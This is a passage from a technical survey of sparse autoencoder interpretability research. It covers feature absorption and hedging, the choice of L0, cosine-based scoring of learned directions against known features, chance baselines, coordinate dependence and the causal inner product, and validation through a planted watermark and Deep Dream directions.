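For q = 0.2, r is 0.24 and the latent's cosine with the parent is still 0.97. In an experiment with this value of q, the latent's cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder vector. If the child is present in three quarters of the parent's occurrences, r rises to 0.85 and the cosine with the parent falls to 0.76.

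A latent can mix two features even when they don't form a hierarchy. When the second feature was more likely to occur with the first, the latent included some of the second unless the L1 penalty was strong. When it was less likely, the latent included a negative amount of it, and a stronger penalty made no difference. Even when the features were independent, the shared offset b absorbed the missing feature's average. Adding a second latent solved the problem for features that were correlated but not hierarchical.

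The researchers compare the two errors as follows:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Features with a latent of their own | Both | Only one |
| Encoder and decoder vectors | Change in different ways | Change in the same way |
| Gets worse with | More latents | Fewer latents |
| Requires | A hierarchy | Any correlation |

To look for hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder vector should lose that part. They measured how far the old vectors moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected for random vectors. The difference was much larger for autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero with 65,536. In one example, a new latent responded to links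 to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to reduce absorption. They order their latents and require the first few, then the first few hundred and so on, to rebuild the activation without the rest. A gap in a general latent's coverage then worsens the smaller groups' reconstructions. But each small group acts like a narrow autoencoder, so hedging gets worse. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder vector and absorption subtracts some, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss to make the two errors partly cancel. In a toy model with three children, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by 0.75 from each group to the next smaller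 one improved several benchmark scores, though one score was better with heavier weights on the small groups. This method adds another setting to tune, and a single value can't balance the errors for every feature.

### The wrong number of active latents

Even with a latent for every feature, an autoencoder can learn mixtures of features if its L0 is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with five orthogonal features, with two active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. With an L0 of 2, a BatchTopK autoencoder learned all five correctly. The researchers then started an autoencoder at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the researchers made the correlations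 negative, the component was negative too. By the same mechanism, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

A larger experiment had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent was a mixture. The mixtures rebuilt the activations better, with a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions at the same L0. The researchers prove that below the true L0 the correct directions aren't even a local minimum of the error. The standard way to compare autoencoders is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the lower curve. At a low L0, this method would rank the correct autoencoder below a wrong one.

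The L0 at the start of training also matters. Autoencoders that started at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 didn't fully recover.

Since the true L0 of a language model is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check. Latents that contain parts of the same features have more similar decoder vectors, so the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder vectors should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in the toy models. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can detect labelled concepts, also worked best near that L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most public autoencoders are too sparse, since many have an L0 below 100.

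The evidence against a low L0 is stronger than the evidence for an L0 of 200. Some curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and the check assumes that similar decoder vectors come from mixing, although the network's own features may overlap. In the absorption study, the latents for first letters in Gemma-2-2B were cleanest at an L0 between 25 and 100. There may be no single L0 that suits all features. At an L0 of 750, the autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B showed signs of both errors, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents were active too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU autoencoders did better than BatchTopK ones at high L0, perhaps because each latent can have its own threshold.

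### The price of one feature per latent

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello offer a common explanation for these errors. They consider orthogonal features of strength 1 and ask what it costs to give each latent a single feature. Every feature that the autoencoder represents uses one active latent when it is present, and every feature that it leaves out adds 1 to the squared error when it is present. Hence

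average error + average number of active latents = average number of features present.

A latent that writes p + c can beat this total. If p and c always occur together, it reconstructs both with one active latent and no error. With separate latents, either both must be active, or only one is active and the error is 1. More generally, the researchers prove that requiring purer latents can never improve the best achievable combination of sparsity and reconstruction. How much the requirement worsens that combination depends on how often features occur together. Their exact formulas hold only under simplifying assumptions, for example that every vector is a plain sum of true directions.

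The mixing therefore minimises the loss, so better optimisation alone won't remove it. A fix has to change the loss, the architecture or the data.

### Extreme sparsity and a reweighted loss

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* studies a case in which the directions are right but the readings can still be wrong. It proves that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error when the autoencoder is tied and has no biases, and the overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. The readings can still be too small or vanish, as in the example with 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. In an opposite pair, strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 give readings of 0.2 and 0. The autoencoder causes little of this last error, because the two features cancel within the activation, and later layers can't recover them either.

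All readings are correct if only one feature is active at a time and no two directions have a positive cosine. The first condition is much stricter than each feature being rare. If 200 independent features are each active 1% of the time, two or more are active together about 60% of the time.

For less sparse features, the paper proposes weighting the error in each coordinate of the activation, with smaller weights for coordinates where many features overlap. Because the overlap is unknown, the method uses each coordinate's variance as a proxy. In a synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, training with the weighted loss recovered the true signal values better when many features were active and reconstructed the activations about as well. On the language model Pythia-160M, it made descriptions of latents more accurate at predicting their activity, by an average of 3.8 percentage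 points across 12 layers, with gains from 0.8 to 6.9.

A drawback is that the result depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the activation space changes the variances, and therefore the weights, without changing the features or their overlaps. The method makes most sense when individual coordinates already tend to represent single features. Also, the gains on Pythia are in interpretability, which is weak evidence of faithfulness.

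### Scoring by angle instead of inner product

The inner product wᵢ · x grows with the length of x, so a long activation can make many latents active without being well aligned with any of them. Most modern language models rescale activations to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward block reads them, which means that the encoder responds to a quantity that these blocks never receive. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replace the reading with

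eᵝ ‖x − b‖ᵃ cos(x − b, wᵢ) + eᵢ,

where training determines β and the exponent a. With a = 1 and encoder vectors of length 1, this is the ordinary inner product up to a constant factor. With a = 0, only the angle counts.

The comparison of the two encoders used layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents and BatchTopK. Both encoders explained 77% of the activations' variance. Each was scored on how accurately its single best latent detected a labelled concept, averaged over eight datasets. The standard encoder scored 0.667, and the new one scored 0.808 with a shared exponent and 0.813 when each latent had its own. The shared exponent settled at about 0.26 during training, and no individual exponent exceeded 0.5. The gain was largest for recognising languages and programming code. The standard encoder was better by 3.5 points on sentiment, so length may carry useful information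 there.

Most of the gain came from latents that had no counterpart in the standard autoencoder. The standard autoencoder's unmatched latents were 22 times as active on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations as on the quarter with the shortest. For the new encoder, the ratio was 4.7. The standard autoencoder's reconstructions of those longest activations were 9.5 times too long. The researchers saw the same problem in an independently trained autoencoder, so it wasn't unique to this baseline. The new encoder didn't make the average latent easier to interpret. By an automated test, about a fifth of latents were interpretable with either encoder.

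This repair changes what counts as a correct reading. Suppose one activation contains only 3 units of a feature, and another contains the same 3 units plus 4 units of an orthogonal feature. The inner product is 3 in both cases, but the cosine falls from 1 to 0.6, so the new encoder reads the feature wrongly by the signal-distractor model. However, a block that rescales its input to a fixed norm shrinks the feature by the same factor. The cosine is therefore closer to how much of the feature the next block can read, although the inner product is faithful to how much the network has written.

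### Using neighbouring patches

In image models, another source of error is that the loss treats each patch separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) points out that shuffling an image's patches leaves the loss unchanged, so a latent that covers half of a lawn in scattered pieces is penalized no more than one that covers a connected half. In practice, several latents often share one object, and each has gaps in its activation map.

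Spatial-SAE splits each latent's value into a smooth part and a local part. A penalty makes the smooth part similar in neighbouring patches, and the local part accounts for edges and small objects. It recovered the true features better than ordinary autoencoders in 288 of 300 settings on synthetic data whose features extended over neighbouring patches. On DINOv2, a vision transformer, its latents matched labelled concepts better with all four sparsity methods tested. Reconstruction got worse, mainly in fine detail. The encoder uses neighbouring patches to estimate the smooth part, so a latent's value no longer depends only on an inner product with the patch's own activation.

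## Scoring learned directions by cosine similarity to known features

When researchers generate artificial activations from directions they choose, they know the true encoding directions. They can then train a sparse autoencoder on these activations and compare its decoder vectors with those directions.

### Matching latents to features

The comparison starts with a table of cosine similarities that has a row for each true feature and a column for each latent. Latents come in no particular order, so a score also has to settle which latent to compare with which feature. Four scores are common:

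- Best-match cosine: take the highest cosine in each feature's row and average over the features. Another name is mean maximum cosine similarity.
- One-to-one matching: pair each latent with at most one feature so that the total of the cosines is as high as possible, then average over the pairs. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing. Researchers often call the result the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), although it is an average of cosines.
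- Recovery rate: count the features whose best match exceeds a threshold, often 0.8, and divide by the number of features.
- Uniqueness: find the feature that each latent matches best, and divide the number of different features found by the number of latents.

In the following example, latents 1 and 2 both follow "boat", and no latent follows "water":

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
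| boat | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| water | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| sky | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The best-match cosine is (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.90)/3, or 0.72. One-to-one matching gives 0.70, because the total is highest when "water" is matched to latent 1 and "boat" to latent 2. The recovery rate and the uniqueness are both two thirds. But averaging the best match of each latent, instead of each feature, would give 0.92, with all three latents above 0.8, and a researcher couldn't tell from that result that "water" is missing.

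Best-match cosine and one-to-one matching differ more when one latent covers two features. Suppose one latent points halfway between two orthogonal features and another is orthogonal to both. The mean best-match cosine is 0.71, since the first latent is the best match for both features. One-to-one matching has to pair one feature with the second latent, at cosine 0, so the mean falls to 0.35.

If an autoencoder has fewer latents than the data has features, one-to-one matching leaves some features unpaired and excludes them from the average score. An autoencoder with 4,096 perfect latents would therefore score 1 on data with 16,384 features, despite missing three quarters of them.

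A cosine threshold of 0.8 is also lenient enough to accept a direction that mixes two features. If the unit vectors s₁ for "boat" and s₂ for "water" are orthogonal, the mixture s₁ + 0.75 s₂ has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with s₁.

Researchers usually compute all these scores from the decoder vectors alone, so the scores evaluate only the encoding directions. Because of feature absorption, a latent can have a cosine similarity of 1 with a feature and still miss many of the feature's occurrences. A matched latent may not activate at all.

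### Good reconstruction with almost no recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions as the true features. Each activation contained about 20 features, which occurred independently and had strengths around 1. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

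In one version of the data, all features were equally common. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity to a learned direction was above 0.8. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK recovered 3 and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that fixing the number of active latents for every activation, as TopK does, leaves training less room to find other solutions.

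In the other version, the rarest features occurred about once in 300,000 activations and the most common ones once in 16. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three architectures recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. Across the two versions, the three weaker architectures explained 67 to 73% of the variance, which on its own would probably have made them look reasonably successful.

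The recovery rate gives a feature that occurs once in 300,000 activations the same weight as one that occurs once in 16. If the recovered 8% were the most common features, they would account for 55% of all feature occurrences, and TopK's 43% would account for 99%. So the poor result with unequal frequencies is partly due to how the score weights rare features, but this weighting doesn't explain the failures in the version with equal frequencies.

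The data are also very crowded. Suppose all strengths are 1 and each filter is the feature's own direction. The 20 features present in an activation then add interference with a standard deviation of about 0.1 × √20 = 0.45 to every other reading. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would give a reading above 1, the average for a feature that is present, so even correct directions would give poor readings. But TopK succeeded, so an autoencoder can learn the directions from such data, even though the other three architectures did not.

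### A larger test with correlations and hierarchies

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a more realistic benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They generate the data in four steps:

1. Draw random unit vectors as the true directions and adjust them slightly to reduce their overlap. The absolute cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is still 0.15 on average.
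2. Choose which features are present. The base frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%, with many rare features and few common ones, and weak correlations link the features.
3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A child can occur only with its parent, at most one child of the same parent can occur at a time, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger.
4. Add up the directions of the present features, each multiplied by its strength, and add a constant offset.

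Each activation contains 34 features on average. By the same rough calculation as above, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.21 times a typical strength, less than half that in the 100-dimensional data.

The recommended autoencoders have only 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this number because autoencoders for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. An autoencoder with fewer latents than features cannot recover every feature perfectly, but each latent could still match one feature perfectly.

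They trained five architectures at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs for each setting. Matryoshka autoencoders had the highest one-to-one score and detected their matched features best, with F1 scores up to about 0.88, but their reconstructions were poor. Matching pursuit autoencoders have no separate encoder; they choose one latent at a time and subtract its contribution from the activation before choosing the next. They had the best reconstructions but did poorly on the other two measures. BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders scored similarly on all three measures.

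Logistic-regression probes trained with the true labels detected the 4,096 most common features with a mean F1 score of 0.97. The activations therefore contained enough information for a linear readout to do much better than the autoencoders.

To see why matching pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other architectures explained less variance. Matching pursuit explained more, even though its recovery and detection scores fell. The researchers conclude that it uses accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. More elaborate encoders may generally do the same, which would be a drawback of closing the amortisation gap.

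In another experiment, when each feature's strength varied more, the one-to-one score for matching directions rose for every architecture, but the F1 score for detecting features fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain that large variations make a feature's direction stand out, while its weak occurrences are hard to tell from interference.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on this benchmark:

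| Architecture | Variance explained, L0 20 | Best-match cosine, L0 20 | Variance explained, L0 100 | Best-match cosine, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Here Matryoshka came last in recovery, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked it first. They didn't test plain TopK, but that doesn't explain why the order of the other three changed. The two teams used different matching scores, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified the part of the Matryoshka loss that revives inactive latents, which improved the result. Neither paper shows which difference matters, and until someone does, it would be rash to choose an architecture based on either ranking.

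In the table, the four architectures rank in the same order by reconstruction and by recovery at an L0 of 20, so comparing architectures by reconstruction isn't always misleading.

### Partly random autoencoders on real models

For real models, researchers often rely on other measures in place of recovery. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these measures can distinguish trained autoencoders from partly random ones. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three baselines:

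- Frozen decoder: the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and training changes only the rest.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder vector can move, but its cosine with its random starting vector must stay at 0.8 or more.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder vectors keep their random starting values, and training changes the thresholds and decoder vectors.

One of the measures was causal editing. The researchers replaced some latent values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 were:

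| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version was also nearly as interpretable, with an automated score of 0.88 against 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The pattern was similar in a later layer of the same model and in Llama-3-8B. It was also similar for TopK, so Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success on their synthetic data to that simplified setting.

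Korznikov and colleagues overstate these results somewhat when they say in summary that the baselines match trained autoencoders. No single baseline came close on every measure. Across all the models, layers and baselines with repeated runs, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The baselines are also only partly random. The frozen-decoder baseline still trains its encoder, and probing uses only the latents' values, which come from the encoder. The soft-frozen decoder can learn encoding directions too. Its vectors can be useful without coming close to a feature, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any random starting vector. If r is the starting unit vector and s is an orthogonal unit vector along a feature,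 then 0.8 r + 0.6 s satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two unrelated vectors in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02.

Tightening the constraint to 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31 with the feature. At that setting, explained variance fell to 0.69, but probing and causal editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68. Those two scores evidently don't require accurate encoding directions. Testing whether they would hold up without any learned directions would need a baseline that freezes both the encoder and the decoder. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a judgment of the method itself.

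### Chance levels

A cosine means little without knowing what unrelated vectors would score. For two random directions in n dimensions, the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. A best-match score has a higher chance level, because it picks the highest of many cosines. Among m random vectors, the best match is roughly

√(2 ln m / n).

For 3,200 vectors in 100 dimensions, this gives 0.40. The approximation is a little too high here, and the exact average is about 0.35. The following table gives the averages for settings in this section:

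| Dimensions | Learned vectors | Standard deviation for one pair | Average best match by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 768 | 4,096 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 2,304 | 73,728 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

In the 100-dimensional data, a best-match cosine of 0.35 is therefore no evidence of learning. In the 768-dimensional benchmark, even the lowest score, 0.309, is well above chance. Chance matches affect the recovery rate much less, because a random vector in 100 dimensions almost never reaches a cosine of 0.8. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution of the highest absolute cosine. Their simplified formula omits the factor of 2 under the square root, although their value of 0.15 fits the version that includes it.

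These levels assume that every direction is equally likely, which is a reasonable assumption for synthetic features drawn that way. Directions in real models are not spread evenly. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that the features found by sparse autoencoders in a language model vary much more along some axes than others, with variances that follow a power law. If the variances along the axes are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the typical cosine between two random vectors is about

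√(Σ λᵢ²) / Σ λᵢ.

In a space with 2,304 dimensions of equal variance, the root-mean-square cosine between two unrelated directions is about 0.02. If the i-th variance is instead proportional to 1/i, it is about 0.15. Unrelated directions in the second space can therefore easily have a cosine that would be very rare in the first.

A stricter baseline uses random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. Korznikov and colleagues used such vectors in their frozen decoders. In the BatchTopK comparison, the explained variance was 0.57 with these vectors and 0.43 with evenly distributed random ones. A learned direction's cosine similarity to a known feature should therefore exceed that of covariance-matched vectors before it counts as evidence of that specific feature.

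### Signs and sparse vectors

Korznikov and colleagues keep the sign of the cosine when they look for a feature's best match, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ignore it. Ignoring the sign is right for methods such as ICA, which can't determine it, but also raises the chance level slightly, from 0.35 to 0.37 in the 100-dimensional data.

Most sparse autoencoders have only non-negative latent values, so the sign of the cosine similarity matters. Suppose the feature "boat" has direction s and a strength a between 0 and 1. An autoencoder could include s in its shared offset and have a latent with value 1 − a and decoder vector −s. It would reconstruct the feature perfectly, since s − (1 − a)s = a s, but the latent would be most active when there is no boat. The decoder vector's cosine similarity to s is −1, which an unsigned score would count as a perfect match. The sparsity requirement makes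 this solution unlikely for a rare feature, but a signed score is still safer.

Cosine similarity can also put certain architectures at a disadvantage. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) saves memory by limiting each decoder vector to d nonzero entries out of n. If the true direction is spread evenly over all n coordinates, the cosine can be at most √(d/n). With 7 nonzero entries out of 512, the limit is 0.12, however well the latent detects the feature.

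Mendoza-Smith therefore measures the overlap between two latents as the number of inputs that activate both, divided by the number that activate at least one. When the sparse vectors had 7 nonzero entries, 85% of the latents had an overlap below 0.1 with every latent of an ordinary autoencoder. The figure was 68% between two ordinary autoencoders with different random starting values, so the sparse vectors led to a somewhat different set of features.

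Cosine similarity is an unfair test of whether two latents detect the same feature, but a fair test of whether a learned vector matches the encoding direction. If the network encodes "boat" along all 512 coordinates, a vector with 7 nonzero entries points in a different direction, so its low cosine is correct.

### Cosine depends on the coordinates

Suppose the true encoding direction is (1, 0) and the learned one is ŝ = (1, 0.2). Their cosine similarity is 0.98. Multiplying the second coordinate of every activation by ten, and dividing the next layer's weights for that coordinate by ten, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the learned direction becomes (1, 2), and its cosine similarity with (1, 0) drops to 0.45.

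The inner product of a filter with an encoding direction doesn't have this problem. For example, the filter w = (0.9, 0.5) gives w · ŝ = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. To give the same readings in the new coordinates, the filter has to become (0.9, 0.05), and its inner product with (1, 2) is still 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state the general rule. If an invertible matrix A changes every activation x to Ax, the two directions change in different ways:

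s → As and w → (A⁻¹)ᵀw.

The inner product w · s stays the same for every A, but cosines between encoding directions stay the same in general only if A rotates or reflects the space and scales it equally in all directions.

The decoder and encoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder follow the same rule. If the autoencoder's offsets change to match, every latent keeps its value. The squared reconstruction error can still change because errors along a stretched axis count for more. An autoencoder trained from scratch in the new coordinates may therefore learn different directions.

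How freely a network's activations can be transformed without changing its output depends on where researchers read them. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens, takes inner products of vectors called queries and keys. In standard attention, any invertible matrix can transform the queries without changing the output, as long as the keys change to compensate. Cosines between keys therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of matrix. This transformation does not affect the residual stream, the running sum of activations that connects the layers, so it is not a reason to avoid measuring angles there.

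Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about that network. But they argue that anyone who wants to generalise should first show that the angles are stable across training runs.

In synthetic data the true directions are known, so researchers can easily supplement the cosine by computing ŵⱼ · sᵢ for every latent j and feature i. This product is the change in latent j's reading, before any threshold, when the activation gains one unit of feature i, and it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. In the earlier example of feature absorption, the first latent's encoder vector is p − c, which gives 1 for the parent and −1 for the child. The −1 means that the child feature lowers the latent's reading, an error that can't be detected from the decoder vector's perfect cosine.

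### The causal inner product

Another response is to replace the ordinary inner product with one that adapts to the coordinates, and the last step of a language model suggests how. In that step, the model gives each word y a score x · γ(y), where x is the final activation and γ(y) is the word's unembedding vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix and the unembeddings by its inverse transpose leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The model's outputs therefore don't determine the angles in either space.

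Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose an inner product that reflects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as a word's language and its grammatical gender roughly can. A causal inner product is one in which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. They estimate it from the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. For two directions u and v in the space of unembeddings, it is

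⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent method of whitening the unembeddings (rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions) and then using the ordinary inner product.

Unembeddings read activations, so u and v are decoding directions. For two encoding directions s and t, the corresponding formula is sᵀ Cov(γ) t. Adding s to the activation changes the score of word y by s · γ(y), so the formula gives the covariance, over all words, between the effects of s and the effects of t. Dividing by the lengths of s and t, measured with the same inner product, gives the correlation between these effects, which is high when s and t raise and lower the scores of the same words.

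In the earlier example, let Cov(γ) be the identity matrix in the original coordinates. The causal cosine between (1, 0.2) and (1, 0) is then the ordinary value, 0.98. Stretching the second activation axis tenfold shrinks the second coordinate of the unembeddings tenfold and its variance a hundredfold. The causal cosine between (1, 2) and (1, 0) is therefore

1 / √(1 + 0.01 × 2²) = 0.98,

the same as before.

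The causal inner product also converts a decoding direction u into its paired encoding direction, Cov(γ)⁻¹u, up to scale. Haufe and colleagues instead multiply a filter by the covariance of the activations. The two conversions can give different directions because the first depends on the vocabulary and the second on the data the network processes.

The argument applies only to the final activations, which the unembeddings act on directly. This is its main limitation for scoring sparse autoencoders, because researchers usually train them on earlier layers, where other parts of the network use the activations first. Beyond the definition of causal separability, the covariance formula also assumes that separable concepts vary independently across the vocabulary, which may not be true of real vocabularies.

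Orthogonality after whitening is also weak evidence that the inner product has captured meaning. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that later findings of orthogonal directions for categories and hierarchies of concepts are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. They found the same geometry in whitened unembeddings that were random and untrained. We would expect this from the chance levels, since whitening removes the uneven variances that make unrelated vectors look similar. The formula is still independent of the coordinates, but that alone doesn't show that it is the right measure of similarity.

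The ordinary cosine may still work well in many trained models. According to *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), the training objective doesn't require the ordinary inner product, but gradient descent can favour it. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) includes a preliminary comparison of two alternatives, a metric related to the causal inner product and the Fisher metric, which measures how much a small change in the activation alters the model's output probabilities.

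## Reference directions when the true features are unknown

The scores in the previous section require the true directions, which are unknown for a real network, so researchers compare learned directions with a substitute. The substitute can be a direction estimated with labels, the path that activations follow while an algorithm optimises an image, or a direction from another training run. What a high cosine shows depends on which errors the learned direction and the substitute could share.

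### A planted watermark

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested EDDP, their clustering method, on a concept they had planted. They took 210 pictures of bishops, knights and rooks and trained a small network on 70% of them to name the piece. They printed the word "rook" as a watermark in the top left corner of half the training pictures of rooks. The network could recognise these rooks by the watermark but needed the shape for the others.

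The network relied heavily on the watermark. Its accuracy was 93% on clean test pictures. When the researchers added the watermark to all the test pictures, the network classified every one as a rook, and its accuracy fell to 34%, roughly the share of rooks.

The last convolutional layer turns each picture into four activations of 16 numbers each. EDDP sorted the training activations into six clusters without using labels, and one of the six detectors responded to the watermark, with an IoU of 0.85. The researchers knew which pictures contained the watermark, so they then calculated its pattern vector, the difference of means described earlier. EDDP's signal vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with this reference. Two random directions in 16 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.25, so the match isn't due to chance.

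The match is more convincing because the two estimates are subject to different errors. All the watermarked training pictures show rooks, but only about a fifth of the others do, so a difference of means over these pictures would contain the watermark's direction plus about 0.8 times the direction for a rook's shape. If these directions were orthogonal and equally strong, the pattern vector would have a cosine of only 0.78 with the watermark's direction. The signal vector largely avoids this error, since nearly all the pictures in its cluster should show rooks. The cosine of 0.99 between the two vectors therefore suggests that the rook's shape hardly affected the pattern vector.

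The researchers also used the learned pair to correct the network without retraining it. They replaced each activation x in the last convolutional layer with

x′ = ReLU(x − m k ŝ),

where m is the detector's output, between 0 and 1, and k is the step that lowers the filter's reading to its average in patches without the watermark.

| Test pictures | Original accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
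| Clean | 93% | 92% |
| Watermarked | 34% | 65% |
| Both together | 64% | 78% |

With a random direction in place of ŝ, accuracy on watermarked pictures didn't change in nine of ten trials and rose by 15 percentage points in the other. One partial success is unsurprising in a space with only 16 dimensions. Using the filter w in place of ŝ didn't help either, even though a step along w lowers the filter's reading more than a step of equal length in any other direction. The improvement with ŝ therefore depended on using the right encoding direction, since lowering the reading doesn't by itself remove the watermark.

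The correction recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. The network misclassified 30% of the watermarked bishops as rooks and 20% as knights, while it had misclassified only 5% of the clean ones. Correcting along the pattern vector would presumably have done no better, because the two vectors are nearly the same. The watermark may change the activations in more than one direction, or the detector may miss some of the affected patches. Even two estimates that agree almost perfectly may therefore describe only part of how a concept changes the activations.

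This was also an unusually easy case. The watermark looks the same in every picture, has a strong effect on the output and shares a 16-dimensional layer with few other concepts. The test set contained only about 63 pictures, so the gain of 31 points amounts to about 20 of them. In ResNet18, a much larger network, the researchers also calculated pattern vectors for many labelled concepts, but they compared how strongly these vectors and EDDP's influenced predictions, not the angles between them. Several of EDDP's pairs often shared a label in that network, so it wasn't obvious which signal vector to compare with which pattern vector.

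### The dreaming direction

Labels cover only some of the concepts that an unsupervised method finds. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore devised a test that derives its reference from the network and the filter:

1. Choose an image in which the detector finds the concept.
2. Change the pixels step by step to raise the filter's reading in the patches where the detector found the concept. The researchers did this with Deep Dream, an existing technique for generating images that strongly excite some part of a network.
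3. Run 40 steps and record the activations of those patches every five steps.
4. Fit a straight line to the recorded activations and orient it the way they moved. This is the dreaming direction.
5. Calculate its cosine similarity to the signal vector.

They ran the test on ResNet18, with 448 learned pairs, and EfficientNet, with 1,120. In each network they drew 100 pairs at random from those whose detectors matched a human label, and used ten images per pair. About 90% of the cosines were above 0.7. Signal vectors calculated from all patches, instead of only those that contained the concept, deviated clearly from the dreaming directions.

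The second result is the more informative one. It suggests that correlated concepts distort encoding directions in real networks too, as they did in the synthetic experiment. A short calculation explains why the test can detect this error. Suppose that an activation contains a s + b d, that the filter reads a correctly, and that both a and b depend on the pixels. A small step that raises a as fast as possible changes the pixels in proportion to the gradient ∇a. The activation then moves along

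‖∇a‖² s + (∇a · ∇b) d.

If the pixel changes that strengthen the concept don't affect the distractor, the second term is zero and the dreaming direction is s, no matter how often the concept and the distractor occur together in photographs. A signal vector distorted by such co-occurrence will therefore differ from the dreaming direction.

The main objection is that the reference comes from w, so the test can't show that w is right. Take the rotated pair from earlier, where r₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 mixes "boat" and "sky" and serves as its own filter. Raising its reading strengthens both features. If the pixels control the two features separately and equally strongly, the activation moves exactly along r₁. If the features also vary independently and by equal amounts in the data, the signal vector is r₁ as well. The pair then gets a perfect score, although r₁ has a cosine of only 0.71 with either true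 direction. The test measures whether the pair matches, meaning whether the activation moves along ŝ as the reading rises.

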